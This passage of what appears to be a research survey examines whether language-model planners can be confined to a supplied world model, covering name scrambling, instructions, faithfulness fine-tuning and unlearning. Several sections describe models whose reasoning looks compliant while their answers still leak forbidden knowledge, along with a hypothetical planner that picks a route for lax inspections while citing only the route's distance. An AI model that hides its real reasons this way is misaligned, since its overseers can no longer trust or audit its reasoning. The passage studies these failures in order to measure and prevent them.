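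Recognising the domains doesn't seem to explain why the model still did so well. In the four domains it never recognised, it lost only 4, 1, 1 and 1 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues conclude that its ability can't be reduced to recalling familiar domains. The number of solved tasks fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If the model had relied on recognition, one would expect a larger drop in the unrecognised domains.

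The result is discouraging for confinement, though. Renaming is meant to stop the planner from connecting a task with what it already knows, and in half the domains it made the connection anyway. The finding rests on what the model wrote, so it doesn't rule out a connection in the other half, where the model might have drawn on a familiar pattern without naming it.

How much this matters depends on what the model recognises. If it recognises Sokoban, it probably uses techniques for pushing boxes, which work in any world and so needn't count as leakage. Recognising a particular town is more serious. Renaming the two roads in the original delivery task does hide which one floods, because they differ only in name. But a realistic road network has many more identifying details. If it has 20 links, each with a whole-number distance from 1 to 10, there are 10²⁰ possible sets of distances, so two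 towns would almost never share one.

The planner would also need to have learned those distances, or enough about the layout to make a good guess. The small models that Chu and colleagues tested would probably fail at this, but a much larger model might not. The firm could make recognition harder by rounding the distances or leaving out some roads, but the plans would be worse without those details.

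### Misleading names

The choice of new names also makes a large difference, and not always in a way that has to do with hiding anything.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) took 40 Blocksworld tasks and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the predicate and action names with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, attempted every version. As more names were replaced, its share of valid plans went from 67.5% to 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0%. The renaming did not change the length of the shortest possible plans, so the planning problems themselves were no harder. The model failed by writing malformed actions or actions whose preconditions did not hold, and it never refused to answer.

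The sample is small. The number of valid plans fell from 27 of 40 (67.5%, 95% confidence interval 52.0% to 79.9%) to 16 of 40 (40.0%, 26.3% to 55.4%), and the intervals overlap slightly. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the small rise at the end is weak evidence of a real improvement.

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, compared different ways of replacing the names in a game's rules. They gave four models the formal rules of 35 games and asked what state each game would be in after five given moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the state exactly right 73.4% of the time with the original names, 64.3% with random strings, 58.3% with numbered placeholders (term1, term2 and so on), and 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words such as "chair" and "forest".

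A random string gives a model no more information about a game than a placeholder like "term1" does, so lost knowledge can't explain the six-point gap between them. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that the model mixes up the placeholders because they look too much alike. Dictionary words produced the lowest exact scores for all four models, probably because their everyday meanings conflict with the rules. A planner that used only the rules should do no worse with "forest" than with a random string, so part of the drop with dictionary words seems to come from interference by outside knowledge.

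Names optimised to mislead a model do far more damage than random ones. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, tested models on three fairly easy tasks, described in ordinary language instead of PDDL. On one task, finding a key and unlocking a door, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 83% of the time with the original names, 73% with random English words, and 14% with the optimised names. When the model instead turned the task into an optimisation problem and wrote code to solve it, the optimised names cut its success rate from 98% to 3%. They also cut the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 93% to 16% when it planned directly.

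Obadinma and Zhu's summary figure, a drop in performance of over 70%, describes the worse cases. In Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 89% to 33%. Its score fell only from 100% to 92% when it had to go to a particular object and saw the result of each action before choosing the next.

Their follow-up experiment matters more for confinement, because it showed that the misleading names had ruined DeepSeek-R1's planning without hiding what the task was about. They asked the model to work out what each name stood for, and on the task of going to an object it recovered most of the original meanings. It then planned well using its own translations. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini could also translate most of the names in Blocksworld, though with more difficulty.

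Renaming makes the planner plan worse, but the planner can still recover what it learned in pretraining, which is the worst combination for anyone hoping to confine it. A lower score is therefore no evidence that renaming has concealed anything.

A firm that still wanted to rename things should probably use random strings instead of words. It could also rename only the roads and places, and leave "drive" and "load" as they are. Knowing what driving means is mostly harmless, and the firm's aim is to hide which road is which. Debnath and colleagues did not test this option, because they renamed predicates and actions instead of objects.

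### Rules that nobody supplied

Some outside knowledge isn't tied to particular names. In farmers, one of the games that Świechowski and colleagues used, common sense suggests that a player who buys or grows one commodity should lose any they hold of a different type, but the written rules don't say so. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when asked whether the rules contained mistakes. But when it and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had to simulate the game from those rules, they proceeded as if the missing rules were there and gave the wrong states as a result.

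This is the most direct sign of leakage in any of these experiments. The game was playable as written, the models were told to follow the written rules, and their output followed a rule that was not among them. However, the models could have extrapolated this rule from the game's other rules instead of drawing on training. Running the game farmers with random strings for names would help to settle this. If the models still filled the gap, the other rules would be the more likely source.

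A delivery planner with the same habit might send the van past a petrol station, even though the supplied model doesn't include fuel. If the links allowed the detour, the validator would accept the plan.

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a small grid world whose hidden rules contradict what a language model would predict. The agent has 24 steps to open a locked door and lift a box in the room beyond. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never works. The blue one works for the first twenty episodes, after which only the green one works, and the agent is not told of the change. Two harder versions each add another unexpected rule. In one, the agent can lift the box only when the door is shut and its hands are empty. In the other, the working key only unlocks the door, and the agent must then open it with empty hands.

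One agent relied entirely on the prior assumptions of its language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It solved about half the episodes of the basic version, but none of 120 in the version where the box can be lifted only when the door is shut, and one of 120 in the version with the two-stage door. Wang and colleagues call such an agent "helpless where one hidden rule contradicts it". In an episode they describe, a similar agent tried the red key three times, found the blue one and opened the door on its fourteenth step. It then failed to lift the box three times in a row because it never shut the door behind it. Their system, EvoBelief, uses the same language model but forms hypotheses about the rules, tests them and keeps those the tests support. It solved between 62% and 95% of episodes in the two harder versions, depending on the version and on whether the keys had switched yet.

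However, nobody had told the first agent the rules about the door and the box, so it did not disregard anything in a supplied model. A perfectly confined planner would also have failed if its supplied model left those rules out. The experiment shows that a language model's expectations can strongly govern its actions when it has no better information, and that a few failed attempts may not change those expectations. It doesn't show what the agent would have done if it had been given the rules.

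Wang and colleagues also ran a partial renaming test, permuting all the names of colours and rooms. On one set of episodes, EvoBelief solved 70% with the ordinary names and 81% with the permuted ones, so its learned rules evidently did not depend on particular words. The agent without learned rules went from 1% to 7%. Permuting colour names leaves the useless key the same colour as the door, so it does not remove the expectation that matching keys open doors. In the delivery task, renaming can likewise hide which road is River Road, but the planner will still know that low-lying roads tend to flood. If the supplied model lists each road's height for some other purpose, the planner can use the heights to avoid the low road.

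### The argument over what renaming shows

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the drop in performance after renaming and the success that remains. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, argue that language models nearly match classical planners by exploiting world knowledge, not by genuine symbolic reasoning. Their main reason is that performance collapses when the names change. Świechowski and colleagues emphasize the remaining success. They conclude that strong models must be able to reason with symbols, since these models can still follow the rules of a game through several moves when the names mean nothing. Corrêa and colleagues accept part of each view. They hold that the consistent drop confirms that models use the meaning of names, while the remaining success suggests that models can also manage without it.

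For the best models, the results fit that middle position better than they fit a collapse. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost one task in eighteen, although GPT-4.1's performance did collapse.

In their own experiment, Gusmão and colleagues kept the ordinary names. They gave models some or all of an agent's actions and asked which of several goals the agent was pursuing. GPT-4o included the right goal among its top answers 44% of the time when given a tenth of the actions, and 45% when given all of them. Gusmão and colleagues take this as a sign that some models stay anchored to their prior beliefs whatever the evidence. It could also mean that GPT-4o handles long lists of actions badly. GPT-5.4, a newer model, improved from 47% to 79% as it was given more actions.

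Both sides also read too much into the scores. Meaningful names supply facts about the world, but they also make it easier to keep track of which thing is which. A person would struggle to follow a recipe in which flour was called x17 and butter q4z, even with a full list of what each ingredient does. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop looks like this kind of confusion. It did worse with numbered placeholders than with the original names, and the gap grew from 9 percentage points after one move to 18 after ten. Some of the remaining success may come from models recognising a domain despite the changed names, though the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that this part is small.

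The argument over whether models can plan from the rules alone is only partly relevant to confinement, because a planner that can do so may still not restrict itself to them. It might correctly work out by symbolic reasoning that the two routes to the clinic are equally short, and then pick Quarry Road because inspections there are lax.

### Why a small drop can hide a large leak

Gemini 3.1 Pro's leakage could be large even though its loss is only 5.7%, so the loss is not a reliable estimate of leakage.

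The most important reason is that the score counts valid plans and ignores which valid plan the model chose. In 100 deliveries like the one to the clinic, a planner given the real names might send every van along Quarry Road. After renaming, it can no longer tell the roads apart and splits the vans about evenly between them. It scores 100% both times, so the drop is zero even though about half of the routes have changed. Unless the planner was just sorting the names alphabetically, its earlier preference came from something it knew about the roads. Only comparing the plans would reveal this, which is why renaming equivariance is a condition on plans and not on scores.

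Even as a measure of success, a net figure hides losses and gains that cancel out. Gemini 3.1 Pro's net loss of 14 tasks includes at least 18 losses and at least 4 gains, based on the domain totals. Those totals are also compatible with 97 losses and 83 gains, though changes that large are unlikely because the model probably solved most of the easy tasks both times.

Comparing a planner's results under original and scrambled names also doesn't detect outside knowledge that it uses in both cases. For example, the planner could recognise the town from its road network whatever the names are.

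Finally, these tasks are freshly generated puzzles about blocks, tiles and spanners. A language model's training can help it solve such puzzles, but can't include facts about the particular objects in them that could leak into its plans. The model might therefore perform almost as well when Corrêa and colleagues scramble the names in their tasks, and still rely heavily on what it knows when the supplied model describes real roads.

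A large drop is just as hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 solved two fifths fewer tasks, but it may have failed because it miscopied the random strings or confused one with another. In that case, the drop would not show whether facts from outside the supplied model had shaped its earlier plans.

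## Instructing or fine-tuning a planner to use only the supplied rules

A firm could tell the planner to use only the objects, rules and distances in the file, and to ignore anything else it learned about the places in training, instead of scrambling the names. Adding an instruction takes almost no effort and avoids the confusion that renaming causes. If it isn't enough, the firm could *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on examples, until it follows the file more reliably.

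### Telling a model to forget

The closest direct test of such an instruction comes from forecasting. Researchers test language models on questions about past events because the answers are already available. But the answers may also be in a model's training data, so some researchers tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date.

Like the delivery planner, this forecaster has facts in its weights that it is supposed to disregard. But knowing the outcome improves a forecast, so leakage raises the forecaster's score, whereas a planner that exploits the lax inspections on Quarry Road scores no better than one that doesn't. A date is also a harder boundary to respect than a file, because the forecaster must keep using most of what it learned and sort its facts by when they became public, while the planner has the permitted facts in front of it. A planner might therefore follow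 its instruction better than a forecaster does, but its failures would be harder to detect.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus (477 according to the abstract, 470 according to the data description). Some questions were settled before any model's training data ended, and the rest were settled after every model's training data had ended. Li and colleagues told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than any of the outcomes. The models therefore had to feign ignorance on the earlier questions but did not know the outcomes of the later ones.

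They graded the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability p that a model gives and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

B = (p − y)²

A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction worked perfectly and the two sets of questions were equally hard, the average score would be the same on both.

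The models did better on the earlier questions, and the instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events, such as elections, are more deeply encoded and so harder to suppress. If they are right, telling a planner to ignore floods would work worst for the roads whose floods were reported most often.

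### Clean reasoning, leaked answers

An auditor could look for leakage in the planner's reasoning. Li and colleagues also had the models reason in writing before answering, and used GPT-4o to look for references to anything after the cutoff date. On a sample of 36 pieces of reasoning, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with those of human reviewers 94% of the time.

The models' reasoning almost always avoided forbidden references, 98.8% of the time for the three reasoning models, which their developers had trained to work through problems at length, and 98.2% for the other six. But the gap between feigned and true ignorance was larger for the reasoning models, at 0.086 versus 0.064 when the models answered directly and 0.097 versus 0.067 when they wrote out their reasoning first.

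The difference in cleanliness is too small to mean much and, with only three models tested, may not generalise. Li and colleagues' explanation, that reinforcement learning rewards both compliant-looking reasoning and correct answers, is plausible but untested. More importantly for confinement, the scores still showed leakage even though nearly all the reasoning passed inspection.

One of their questions was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough anchor, and then answered 4%. There was no ceasefire. Nothing in the quoted reasoning breaks the rule, and a good forecaster who knew nothing of 2023 could have given the same number, so the leak can be detected only by averaging over many questions. A delivery planner that used outside knowledge to choose Quarry Road but cited only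 its distance would be just as hard to catch.

*GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning about supplied documents, likewise distinguishes whether the documents support a reasoning step from whether that step reflects how the model reached its answer.

### Were the later questions harder?

One objection to the forecasting result is that the later questions may have been harder than the earlier ones. If so, the models would have done worse on them even if the instruction had worked perfectly.

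Li and colleagues' best answer uses questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's around the turn of the year, so only DeepSeek-V3.2 could have learned the outcomes. It scored 0.136 on these questions, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1 (lower is better). On questions whose outcomes neither model could have known, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, with 0.23 against 0.21, so better forecasting ability doesn't explain its lead on the 2024 questions.

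DeepSeek-V3.2 might have benefited from background news from late 2024 rather than from the outcomes themselves. The instruction also forbade using that news, so the distinction doesn't matter here.

The timing supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.1's average score got worse by about 0.13 at September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at January 2025. A general rise in difficulty would have affected both models at the same time.

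Human forecasters also found the two sets of questions about equally hard. The Metaculus community's early predictions scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a gap of 0.011. Li and colleagues compare this with a gap of about 0.13 for the models. That figure is nearly twice the gaps they report for instructed models, so it probably describes the models without the instruction. The gaps for instructed models are still about six to eight times the human one. Difficulty may explain a little of the result, but it is very unlikely to explain most of it.

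Other forecasting tests don't rely on the instruction. *OracleProto* (2026) admits a model only if its knowledge ends by the prediction date, and *WorldReasoner* (2026) drops any question that was already open before the model's training cutoff. The firm can't use either method, because people wrote about River Road's floods long before any available model finished training.

### Facts that matter only indirectly

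The firm will ask its planner for a route, not whether River Road floods, but the flooding could influence the answer without being mentioned. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They told three models to act as if they had an earlier knowledge cutoff, and asked three kinds of question.

The first kind of question was directly about a forbidden fact, such as who the US president is when the cutoff is 2022. The second was about what a word meant before its meaning changed, such as "TikTok" in 2010. In the third, the forbidden fact affected the answer only indirectly. With a cutoff of 2018, for instance, the correct answer is that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff.

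The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on direct facts and 70.0% on word meanings, but only 19.2% when the answer depended on a fact's effects. The route question is most like the third kind.

Reasoning models did much better on the third kind. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%, compared with 12% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that reasoning models leaked more, but the two experiments measure different things. Gao and colleagues offered two answers, one of which fitted the earlier date, and counted a success if the instruction changed the model's choice. A reasoning model can work out that the Olympics come every four years and pick 2020. Most forecasting questions can't be worked out this way, so the model has to choose a probability, and what it knows can influence that choice. Choosing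 between two equally short routes is similar, because reasoning from the file can't settle it.

Better prompts help models keep to a knowledge cutoff. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models write one or two short sentences before answering. In *Self-Recall* the model restates its cutoff, and in *Question-Recall* it gives relevant, dated facts from before the cutoff. The table shows how often three models chose the correct answer when the forbidden fact mattered only through its effects.

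| Model | Cutoff instruction alone | With "think step by step" | With Self-Recall, then Question-Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success. Asai and colleagues think it leads models to bring up relevant events from after the cutoff. But it helped Llama when they asked whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before each event. Llama's success rose from 72.0% to 82.2%. The two recall prompts together raised it to 89.5%, though Llama still said that about one in ten of the events had occurred.

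How often a model changes its answer depends heavily on the choice of questions. Given the same instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer 14% of the time in an experiment by Gao and colleagues and 57% of the time in one by Asai and colleagues, who kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff.

A firm could adapt these prompts by having the planner restate that it may use only the file and quote the lines relevant to its choice. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) uses a stricter version for forecasting. The model must list every fact it will use, with the date it became public, and then cite those facts by number. Either version would make open violations easier to spot, but the clean reasoning Li and colleagues reported suggests it wouldn't reveal hidden ones.

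A model can also succeed in these experiments without being confined. It can use the forbidden fact to work out what to leave out, and so give the answer an ignorant person would give. It may also overcorrect. Suppose a planner told to ignore floods always sends its vans down River Road, so that its plan shows no sign of having considered them. If the road stayed dry, it would have split the vans evenly between routes. Its plan still depends on whether the road floods, so it has leaked by the strict definition, even though the flood risk is a reason to avoid River Road.

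### When the file contradicts what the model learned

In the delivery example, the supplied model leaves out the floods. It could also contradict what the language model learned, for instance by listing a road's distance as 5 when it is really 9. Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*. Conflicts are easier to study than omissions because the answer shows which source the language model used.

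In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and asked whether one event causes another. The models were right at least 90% of the time when the premise agreed with what they already knew, but their accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the level expected from guessing, when it contradicted their knowledge. In one example, the premise is that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti.

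This experiment is weak evidence about confinement. To answer yes, a model has to accept the premise and use the fact that cacti grow in deserts, which the prompt doesn't mention, so a perfectly confined model couldn't answer. One version of the prompt also invited the models to extrapolate beyond the given context, so some of the "wrong" answers may come from reasonable readings of an odd question. The experiment does show that setting aside one fact while using related ones is difficult. A planner that should know what driving means but not which roads flood has to do something similar.

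In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) found that a plain instruction can almost perfectly restrict models to a supplied document. The study gave five models a one-sentence document with a false answer to a factual question, such as the wrong director for a film. When told to answer only from the document and use no prior knowledge, all five gave the document's answer essentially every time on 100 questions. When told to use their own knowledge instead, with the same document in view, GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71% of the time.

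Without either instruction, the models' behaviour depended on the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false sentence 99.1% of the time when it came with the question, but 85.1% of the time when the model had already given its own answer. In the second case, it accepted the falsehood for 95.3% of obscure facts and 71.7% of well-known ones.

Judging by the two experiments, an instruction seems to work well when the supplied text contains the whole answer and the model only has to repeat it. This was true of Jeripity Venkata's questions but not of Yamin and colleagues'. Planning involves both kinds of question. If the file gives a distance of 5, an instructed planner will probably use 5. But if two routes are equally short, the file doesn't determine which one to take, so the planner has no answer to repeat. The firm most needs the instruction to work in such cases.

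Models also follow supplied information more readily when it is plausible. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) wrote convincing documents supporting wrong answers to health, economics and psychology questions that all five of their models normally got right. The models mostly adopted the documents' answers, but they mostly kept their own on *FaithEval*, an older test with more blatant false claims. So a planner might accept a slightly wrong distance but override one that looks absurd, although Luo and colleagues didn't tell their models to rely on the documents alone.

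The models mentioned the conflict in only about a third of their answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. People who want reliable advice will see the omission as a fault, and a firm would surely want to know that its file has a distance wrong. But a strictly confined planner could never give that warning, because doing so would depend on outside knowledge.

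### Training a model to follow the text

Prompting does not change a model's weights. Several groups have instead trained models to be *faithful to context*, meaning that their answers agree with the supplied text even when that text is false.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) measures this with passages that lack the answer, contradict each other or contradict common knowledge. The paper found that even the leading models of the time often struggled, and that larger models were not necessarily more faithful. According to *HalluLens* (2025), models had particular trouble with passages that contradict common knowledge, often answering from common sense instead.

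Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, trained models to answer more faithfully from a supplied passage, even when it contradicts what they remember. They wrote passages about true facts and replaced some of the facts with false ones. In one example, the footballer Bobby Moore becomes a citizen of the United States, whose head of state becomes Željko Komšić. The model must then say who leads the country of which Moore is a citizen. The faithful answer is Komšić, and the "stubborn" answer, drawn from memory, is Charles III.

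The training minimises

L = −E log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

x is the passage with its question, y⁺ is the faithful answer and y⁻ is the stubborn one. π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the faithful answer, and less likely to give the stubborn one, than the original was. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the original.

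Bi and colleagues report relative improvements of 35% to 280% across four small models, all from low starting points. Qwen2-7B, which improved the most, went from 24.0% to 74.3% on questions with a single altered fact, and from 10.0% to 54.9% on chains in which every fact was altered. Despite this large gain, the trained model still didn't give the faithful answer in nearly half the chains.

### Why following the file is different from forgetting

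Bi and colleagues also tested what their models could recall without a passage to follow. The trained models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, changed by about two percentage points at most. The researchers present this as an advantage, and it is one for a chatbot, but it is a drawback for confinement because the outside knowledge is still in the weights.

The loss compares two answers to a prompt that contains a passage, and has no term for what the model can recall without one. Training on this loss therefore changes when the model uses its knowledge but doesn't reward erasing it.

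By the data-processing inequality, the weights set an upper limit on leakage. Removing knowledge, for example by unlearning, would lower that limit. Training a model to follow M leaves the limit roughly unchanged and is meant to keep actual leakage well below it. Whether this works on a new task depends on how well the training generalises.

Training for faithfulness also rewards the model only where its memory and the text give different answers. In the delivery task, River Road and Quarry Road are both faithful to the file. A model trained this way could therefore obey every rule and use every distance it is given and still choose Quarry Road for its lax inspections, unless its developers also trained it to break ties in a fixed way.

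Removing knowledge doesn't replace this training, however, because a model that had lost every fact about River Road could still misread the file.

### Training that strengthens reliance on memory

Fine-tuning can also make a model less responsive to the supplied text while its answers improve. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in *on-policy distillation*, in which a small "student" model writes answers and a larger "teacher" model corrects it word by word. The student had 4 billion weights and answered questions about scientific papers. Xu and colleagues then edited one crucial fact in each paper so that the paper supported a different answer, and asked the same questions again.

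| | Before distillation | After ordinary distillation | After paired distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0% | 52.4% | 51.9% |
| Correct on the edited paper | 44.5% | 39.2% | 42.7% |
| Kept the old answer after the edit | 20.1% | 35.8% | 25.9% |

The last row counts only questions that the model had answered correctly on the original paper. Xu and colleagues call this failure *evidence bypass*. It grew most on questions where the student, before training and without seeing the paper, already favoured the original answer. Distillation added about 20 percentage points of bypass for the quarter of questions with the strongest such preference, and about 5 for the quarter with the weakest.

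The delivery task illustrates the cause. If the firm trains its planner on accurate files about real towns, a planner that reads the distances will give the same answers as one that remembers them, so the training can't favour reading over remembering. Xu and colleagues instead train on pairs of documents that support different answers to the same question, so a model can't get both right from memory alone. In their experiment, this removed most of the added bypass, but the student still kept its old answers more often than it had before any distillation. The firm could use the same method by giving the planner two versions of each town with different distances.

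Training on altered facts can teach a model a shortcut. Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts, then fine-tuned them on questions with a false premise. The models soon learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned. They never became good at recognising when the premise was irrelevant, although it was irrelevant in a third of the fine-tuning examples. When Yamin and colleagues instead mixed such questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the type of question the models found hardest. Fine-tuning may therefore come too late to teach this skill well, though results from very small models may not hold for large ones.

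### What fine-tuned planners learn

A firm might also fine-tune a model on planning, hoping that a better planner would depend more on the rules and less on anything else. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) examined what such training teaches in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and on a simple logistics domain with packages and an airplane. The fine-tuned model produced valid plans that reached the goal on about 99% of new problems of the same size.

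Emami and colleagues then looked for the rules inside the model using *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted almost perfectly whether a proposed action was valid. They also predicted some facts about the current state, such as whether the hand was empty, but did poorly on others, including which block was on which. The researchers conclude that the model had recovered the rules only partially. They did not test whether the model used the information the probes detected.

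Another test compared the probabilities that models gave to possible next actions. A model that had learned to follow the rules should rank every valid action above every invalid one. Models trained on efficient plans from a conventional planner did this in 9% of Blocksworld cases and 4% of logistics cases, while models trained on random sequences of valid moves did it about 80% of the time. Efficient plans show a model which moves are good, but do little to teach it the difference between a bad valid move and an invalid one.

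With both kinds of training, the models did worse on larger problems. The models trained on efficient plans solved 59% of problems with six blocks and 6% of those with ten. The models trained on ordinary random moves solved none with six or more. A planner that worked from the rules would also do worse on larger problems, but one extra block shouldn't reduce its success rate to zero.

Emami and colleagues trained the model on examples that each contained a goal, a starting state and a plan, but not the rules of the domain. The model had to learn those rules into its weights, which made them part of its outside knowledge, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that it could be confined to supplied rules. If a firm trained a delivery planner this way and later changed its loading rules, the planner would keep following the old ones, because the new rules would never appear in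 its input.

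## Removing outside knowledge after training

Training a planner to follow its file leaves the facts about River Road in its weights. *Unlearning* is meant to remove such facts by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned them. If this worked, the firm wouldn't have to rely on the planner to follow its file, because the planner would no longer have those facts to leak.

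### The unlearning objective

The firm starts with two collections of text. The *forget set* contains what the model should lose, such as newspaper reports about floods on River Road. The *retain set* contains examples of what it should keep, such as planning problems and ordinary writing about driving. The firm then trains the model further, so that it gets worse at predicting the forget set and stays as good as before on the retain set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey from September, give the objective that most such methods minimise:

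J(θ) = λ₁ L_forget(θ) + λ₂ L_retain(θ) + γ Ω(θ, θ₀)

Here θ stands for the weights during unlearning and θ₀ for the original weights. L_retain is the usual prediction loss on the retain set, L_forget is a loss that falls as the model forgets the forget set, and Ω is an optional penalty for moving far from the original model. The constants λ₁, λ₂ and γ set the balance among these terms.

The simplest choice for L_forget is the usual prediction loss with its sign reversed, so that lowering J raises the loss on the flood reports. This method is called *gradient ascent*. Its weakness is that the prediction loss, −log P, grows without limit as the probability P approaches zero. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of "flooding" long after the model has stopped predicting it, and often damages unrelated abilities.

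A widely used alternative, *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), compares the model's current probability for each forget-set answer with the original model's. As the current probability falls, that answer changes the weights less. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports that this greatly slows the collapse that gradient ascent tends to cause.

A model that had never read about River Road would still give "flooding" some probability after "River Road closed again after", because roads do flood. The aim is to match that probability, not to minimize it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "unlearning" should mean producing results close to indistinguishable from those of a model retrained from scratch on the same training text without the forget set. They regard teaching a model to refuse questions, or to give a different answer, as separate goals that need other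 names.

By this standard, perfect unlearning would confine the planner with respect to the facts on the list. Suppose River Road floods in one world and stays dry in another, and the training text of the two worlds differs only in what people wrote about the road's condition. If the forget set includes all of that writing, the remaining text is the same in both worlds, so retraining on it would give the same planner, which would choose each route with the same probability. The forget set must also include reports that the road stayed open all winter, since those would exist only in the dry world.

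### Forgetting everything outside the supplied model

Unlearning benchmarks specify a narrow topic to forget. Confinement would require the planner to forget, or at least never use, everything outside M. In the delivery task, that includes the floods, the inspections, the school traffic, the weak bridge, last year's burglary at the depot, and any other fact that could favour one road. No list of these facts exists. The firm could list the lax inspections only if it already knew about them, and then it could add them to M instead. The facts that most need removing are those nobody at the firm has thought of, so the firm cannot list them.

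A firm with access to the training text could collect every document that mentions a place in M, without reading any of them. This would catch the direct reports, but other documents can support the same conclusion. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model made to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also forget that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. In the delivery example, an article about insurance costs beside the river might never name the road, and neither might a general account of why low-lying roads flood, which the planner could combine with a map. If the firm adds all such material to the forget set, it will soon remove much of the model's knowledge about roads, weather and towns.

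The next task may concern a different town, so the firm has to choose between a new forget set for every task and one enormous set that covers them all. Because M is supposed to supply every fact the planner needs, the planner could in principle forget all facts about all places and keep only its language and planning skills. But pretraining mixes skills with facts, and forgetting on that scale is far beyond anything researchers have tested. By Li's estimates of storage capacity, a model with 100 billion weights could hold more than 20 billion facts the size of a founding year.

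Existing methods already work poorly on hundreds of items. The benchmark TOFU has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, then make it forget some. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared their method with earlier ones as the forget set grew. The table gives the results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Each score is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, so a score near zero means the test easily distinguishes the two.

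| Method | 40 questions forgotten | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Some of this decline comes from the test, because a p-value falls as the number of questions grows, even if the difference between the two models stays the same. TULIP scored 0.72, so the collapse isn't inevitable at this size. On a model with 3 billion weights, however, TULIP's score fell from 0.77 to 0.16.

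Unlearning a new forget set for every task can also erode the model's general ability. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) had a model unlearn five sets in succession, and found that it lost considerably more general ability than when it unlearned the sets independently to a similar degree. Each round also weakened the model's memory of material in later sets, which led to larger changes in its weights when it unlearned those sets. The firm could avoid this cumulative damage by restoring the original weights before each task, since the model doesn't need to keep the last town forgotten. The firm would then have to pay for a new round of unlearning, and check the result, every time it planned a delivery in a new place.

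### Deletion or suppression

A model that no longer gives an answer may still have the knowledge behind it. The survey calls this *behavioural suppression* and distinguishes it from removing the knowledge's influence on the model.

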